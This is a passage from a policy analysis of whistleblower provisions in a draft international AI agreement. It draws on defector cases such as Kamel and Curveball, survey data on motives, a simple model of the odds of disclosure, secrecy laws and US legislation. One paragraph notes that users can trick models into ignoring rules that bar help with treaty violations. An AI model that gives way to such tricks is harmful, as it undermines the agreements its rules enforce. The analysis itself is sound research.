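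In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at a chicken farm, and claimed that Kamel had hidden them there. UN officials first interviewed Kamel two days after that handover, so the government had evidently acted on what it expected him to reveal. This supports the idea that fear of an informant can change a state's behaviour. But the fear had not stopped Iraq from cheating, and it had this effect only after the defection, when Iraq was trying to limit the damage.

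Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons after the Gulf War. American officials later used his defection to argue that defectors revealed more than inspections did, but they did not mention that statement. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen sent to punish him killed him within days.

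Before the invasion, the UN Security Council tried to make it easier for other insiders to talk. Resolution 1441, of November 2002, let inspectors interview Iraqis in private, inside or outside the country, and help their families travel with them. This is the nearest precedent to have taken effect for the draft agreement's offer of safe passage, and it bound a state that did not want to cooperate. The results were poor. By 7 March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. No interview had taken place abroad when the inspectors withdrew later that month. The inspectors had less than four months, so this is weak evidence of how a permanent programme would perform. But the Iraqi government could also tell whom to watch from who was invited to leave with their family, and could still threaten relatives who stayed behind.

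The most influential informant of those months was already abroad. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", had sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed about a hundred reports to the Americans but did not let the CIA question him before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. Three days later, UN inspectors visited a site Curveball had described and found nothing to support his account, but the invasion went ahead in March.

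Investigators established after the invasion that Curveball had made the story up, and he admitted it to the *Guardian* in 2011. A US commission that reviewed the failure in 2005 found that analysts had relied too heavily on him. One of the few other sources that seemed to support him was someone American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. Curveball kept his home in Germany and later became a citizen.

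His case matters for the draft agreement because asylum can attract liars as well as protect honest witnesses. The requirement of "credible information" would not have excluded him, since experienced officials found him credible. An inspection could have exposed him, and the visit to the site he described began to do so, but governments had to be willing to wait for the results.

### How far the cases can be generalised

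Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu, Kamel and Curveball all told their stories outside the country they accused. None of them reported confidentially to an international body from inside a secret project, as people using the CTB's channels would. The cases therefore support asylum and safe travel more than reporting from within. Seniority may also have mattered, since Pasechnik could go to Paris because Biopreparat trusted him. An agreement that made governments nervous about defectors might end such trips for people with similar knowledge.

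Independent confirmation distinguished the reports that improved governments' knowledge from the one that misled them, though it did not always come before governments acted. Site visits, Alibek's testimony and later Yeltsin's admission confirmed what Pasechnik had said. Experts could compare Vanunu's account with his photographs, and Kamel's defection led to documents that inspectors could study for years. Curveball's claims had no reliable support but still contributed to a war.

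These are also only the cases that became public. Informants whom an intelligence service successfully protected may be missing, which would make whistleblowing look rarer and more dangerous than it is. Secrets that nobody revealed are missing too, and their absence would make whistleblowing look more effective than it is. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and decided in 1989 to end the programme, but its government did not officially confirm this until March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme for years, but no insider had publicly exposed the weapons while they existed. If South Africa had destroyed them and said nothing, the case might not appear in the record.

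## Would insiders come forward, and would their reports be enough?

A few famous defectors cannot show how often people inside a secret project speak up. There is better evidence about motives, mainly from Americans who reported companies and government agencies. Most of them acted at least partly from conscience, and many suffered for it. Whether conscience would be enough to expose a secret state project depends on how many people know about it and what their government does to keep them silent.

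### Why people report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from two public lists of notable cases, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence. Whistleblowers have a reason to sound altruistic, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's and left a motive blank when the evidence was thin.

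At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation; the exact share is uncertain because the records have gaps. Some lost their jobs, and four received death threats.

Before reporting, at least 43 percent of them had worried about retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act. The whistleblower clause directly addresses the fear of retaliation but can do less about the doubt, because an accused member of the Executive Council could veto an inspection.

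At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing, which workers might not if a project carefully divided tasks among them. Between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in the wrongdoing. Insiders who had taken part would have reason to hesitate before reporting under the draft agreement, because it offers no immunity.

The sample is seriously limited, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Every case in it is famous and successful, and 73 percent are American. It has no comparison group of people who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, so the 87 percent figure describes only the motives of people who spoke up. A treaty negotiator cannot use it to estimate what share of worried employees would do so. The organisations were also large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, while a state hiding a banned project would try to keep it small.

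### Should the agreement pay informants?

Beri and Baker favour paying whistleblowers. Money played a modest role in their sample of 30 whistleblowers, possibly because it was rarely offered. Only four used a legal process that could have rewarded them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. They also argue that AI employees need more compensation than most, because they may give up very high salaries and be unwelcome in a small industry.

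Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Merrill Lynch, a bank that paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case about misuse of customers' money. The three people who had exposed the misuse received $83 million.

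This formula would be hard to copy in the draft agreement, which doesn't provide for any fines that whistleblowers could be paid a share of. The parties would have to agree on how much to pay for information about, say, a hidden cluster.

A common worry is that money would drive out moral motives. Beri and Baker report that the experimental evidence conflicts. They also cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies under an American law that entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Those people still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons.

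The political objection is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues warn that rewards would look like paying people to turn against their own countries. A government could use that charge to discredit an honest informant, and a legislature could use it to reject the treaty. Payment from a rival state would be especially vulnerable to it. A joint fund that replaced lost income would be easier to defend than a bounty. It would still help a technician who had to flee with a family, but not someone who had no safe way to report.

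### How many people would know?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in papers and announcements from six developers, and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. They think the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

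The best guide to how many insiders a single project would have is the list of contributors to a known model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. DeepSeek-V3, whose paper lists 199 authors, is a closer match for a banned project because its training run used only about three times the draft agreement's upper limit on compute.

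A simple model shows why these numbers matter. Suppose N people know about a violation, and each has the same small chance r of reporting it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them are still silent after t years is exp(−N·r·t), so the chance of at least one report is:

P = 1 − exp(−N·r·t)

The values of r below are invented, because Beri and Baker's sample cannot supply a real one.

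| People who know (N) | r = 0.001, one year | r = 0.001, five years | r = 0.0001, one year | r = 0.0001, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 92% | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

If each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting each year, a project with 500 insiders will probably produce a report within two years, while one with 50 will probably stay secret for more than a decade. Cutting the number of insiders by 90% helps the violator about as much as making each person ten times less likely to report.

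Time matters just as much. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If 50 people knew and r were 0.001, the chance of a report during the run would be under 2 percent. People would have more time to report if they knew while the chips were being bought and the site prepared, but if they reported only after the run, the model would already exist.

The assumption that insiders decide independently is doubtful, because colleagues on a secret project have passed the same screening, face the same threats and hear the same justification for the work. Suppose that r is 0.002 in half of all projects, and zero in the other half because the staff are so loyal or frightened. The average is still 0.001, but with 500 insiders the chance of a report falls from 39 to 32 percent in the first year, and from 92 to 50 percent over five years. Waiting longer would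 barely raise that chance, because nobody in the second group of projects would ever report. Those projects are also likely to be the ones that a determined government runs.

The model also counts a report as a success even if nobody believes it. If officials would act on only one report in four, r should be a quarter as large.

### Loyal staff and secrecy laws

Harack, Trager and colleagues give the most sceptical assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects. A state could choose loyal people for the work, hide the violation from anyone who might meet a foreign official, and privately threaten those who knew about it or their families. The other side could not rule out any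 of this.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a partial answer. Encrypted messaging offers little protection to someone whose office has cameras and whose computer may be compromised. The agreement could instead require each state to send relevant employees, on a regular schedule, to a nearby building that the other side has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time so nobody stood out. Inside, employees could review their employer's official declarations and say whether these matched what they knew. This could expose a lie even if the employee did not know about the violation it concealed.

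A state might leave the guilty team off the list of visitors. Inspectors could look for gaps by checking publication records, social media, and whether the number of declared staff was normal for the work. But the proposal concedes that enough loyalty and compartmentalisation might defeat it. The draft agreement does not provide for such visits. Its nearest equivalent is the interviews under Article IX, which the researcher's own government may oversee.

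If only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, a government that chooses staff for loyalty may exclude some of the people it most needs. This would slow an ambitious training project more than a small research group.

Secrecy laws add to the pressure, since both China and the United States imprison people for revealing state secrets. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked classified American documents, and both were identified and imprisoned.

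A treaty could reduce this danger by distinguishing reports from leaks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what an informant may disclose. Informants could describe a violation in enough detail for it to be investigated, but they generally could not share copies of models, data or code. If each country wrote these limits into its secrecy laws, an engineer could report a hidden cluster without committing a crime. The draft agreement bars retaliatory prosecution but does not set such limits.

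Whistleblowing would expose the United States more than China. An American whose employer ignored a complaint could go to a member of Congress, a court or a newspaper, while a Chinese employee would have fewer independent places to go. At least 83 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported to someone outside their organisation, so the difference could be large. American negotiators might fear that China would learn more from American insiders than the United States learned from Chinese ones. Scheduled visits in both countries would make opportunities to report more equal, but Chinese employees would still have more to fear from using them. The United States would still have to rely more on its intelligence services than on whistleblowers to monitor China.

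### False and planted reports

Whoever receives tips must pick out the few that matter. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, according to Beri and Baker. These figures show how much sorting a popular programme requires, but they do not give a success rate, because a reward can come years after the tip and some useful tips earn nothing. Critics say that the SEC's team for sorting tips has only 30 to 50 people, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips a year for each of them.

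Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm unless they succeed so often that honest organisations expect to be punished anyway, which removes the advantage of obeying the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes paying rewards only after independent confirmation. This is sensible for rewards, but informants need protection sooner, since they may be in danger from the day they report.

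A rival state could also plant a report, either to get inspectors inside a military site for reasons unrelated to AI or to use up a country's yearly quota of challenge inspections. Harack and colleagues say careful rules must prevent the first kind of abuse. The CTB would expose some planted tips by checking them against chip records and satellite images, but it may have little to check them against when they concern small clusters or banned research.

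### Fewer people, more AI

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models, so a government could use those models on a secret project and employ fewer engineers. In the example above, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 50 would lower the chance of a report within a year from 39 to 5 percent.

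*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that some people would still be involved even if AI did all the engineering. Somebody would have to order the project, run the data centre and maintain the equipment. But managers who approved a violation are unlikely to report it, and a maintenance worker may not know what the chips are computing.

The same paper suggests that AI models could act as whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who did so would become potential informants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's 2024 report, considers a related rule under which models would refuse to help break treaties. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that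 it would take between one and a hundred years, with a question mark after the hundred. They note that users could still trick the models of the time into ignoring their rules. In the first years of an agreement, AI is therefore more likely to reduce the number of potential informants than to increase it.

### How verification studies disagree

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they assume different opponents and different levels of cooperation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They stress that both have precedents and need no new technology, which would make them critical if states needed verification soon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblowers among six largely independent layers of verification but calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator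 needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions and reach the most negative conclusion.

Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a national technical means, a method that a state can use without its rival's permission. A Chinese engineer who walks into an American embassy fits this description. But they warn that a state could block its employees from contacting a verifier. To address this, they suggest regular in-person meetings, which would need the rival's consent. Whistleblowing without that consent is possible but likely to be rarer and more dangerous.

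The studies also share authors. Scher worked on the Oxford report and both MIRI documents, Baker worked on two of the others, and Peter Barnett worked on both the draft agreement and the study by Wasil and colleagues. Their shared conclusions are therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusions from separate teams would be. Most of their objections concern whistleblowing under AI agreements in general rather than MIRI's clause specifically.

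### What protects AI employees now

Existing and proposed laws deal mainly with employers. Scher and colleagues point to Recital 172 of the EU AI Act, which extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 of 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers.

A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would let employees report AI security vulnerabilities and violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the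 bill, and cites complaints that AI companies use severance and non-disclosure agreements to keep staff quiet. As of June 2026 the bill was still in its first committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

If it passed, the bill would protect an engineer who warned American officials about an American company. An American or Chinese engineer who told an international body about their own government's secret project would need the further protections in MIRI's clause.
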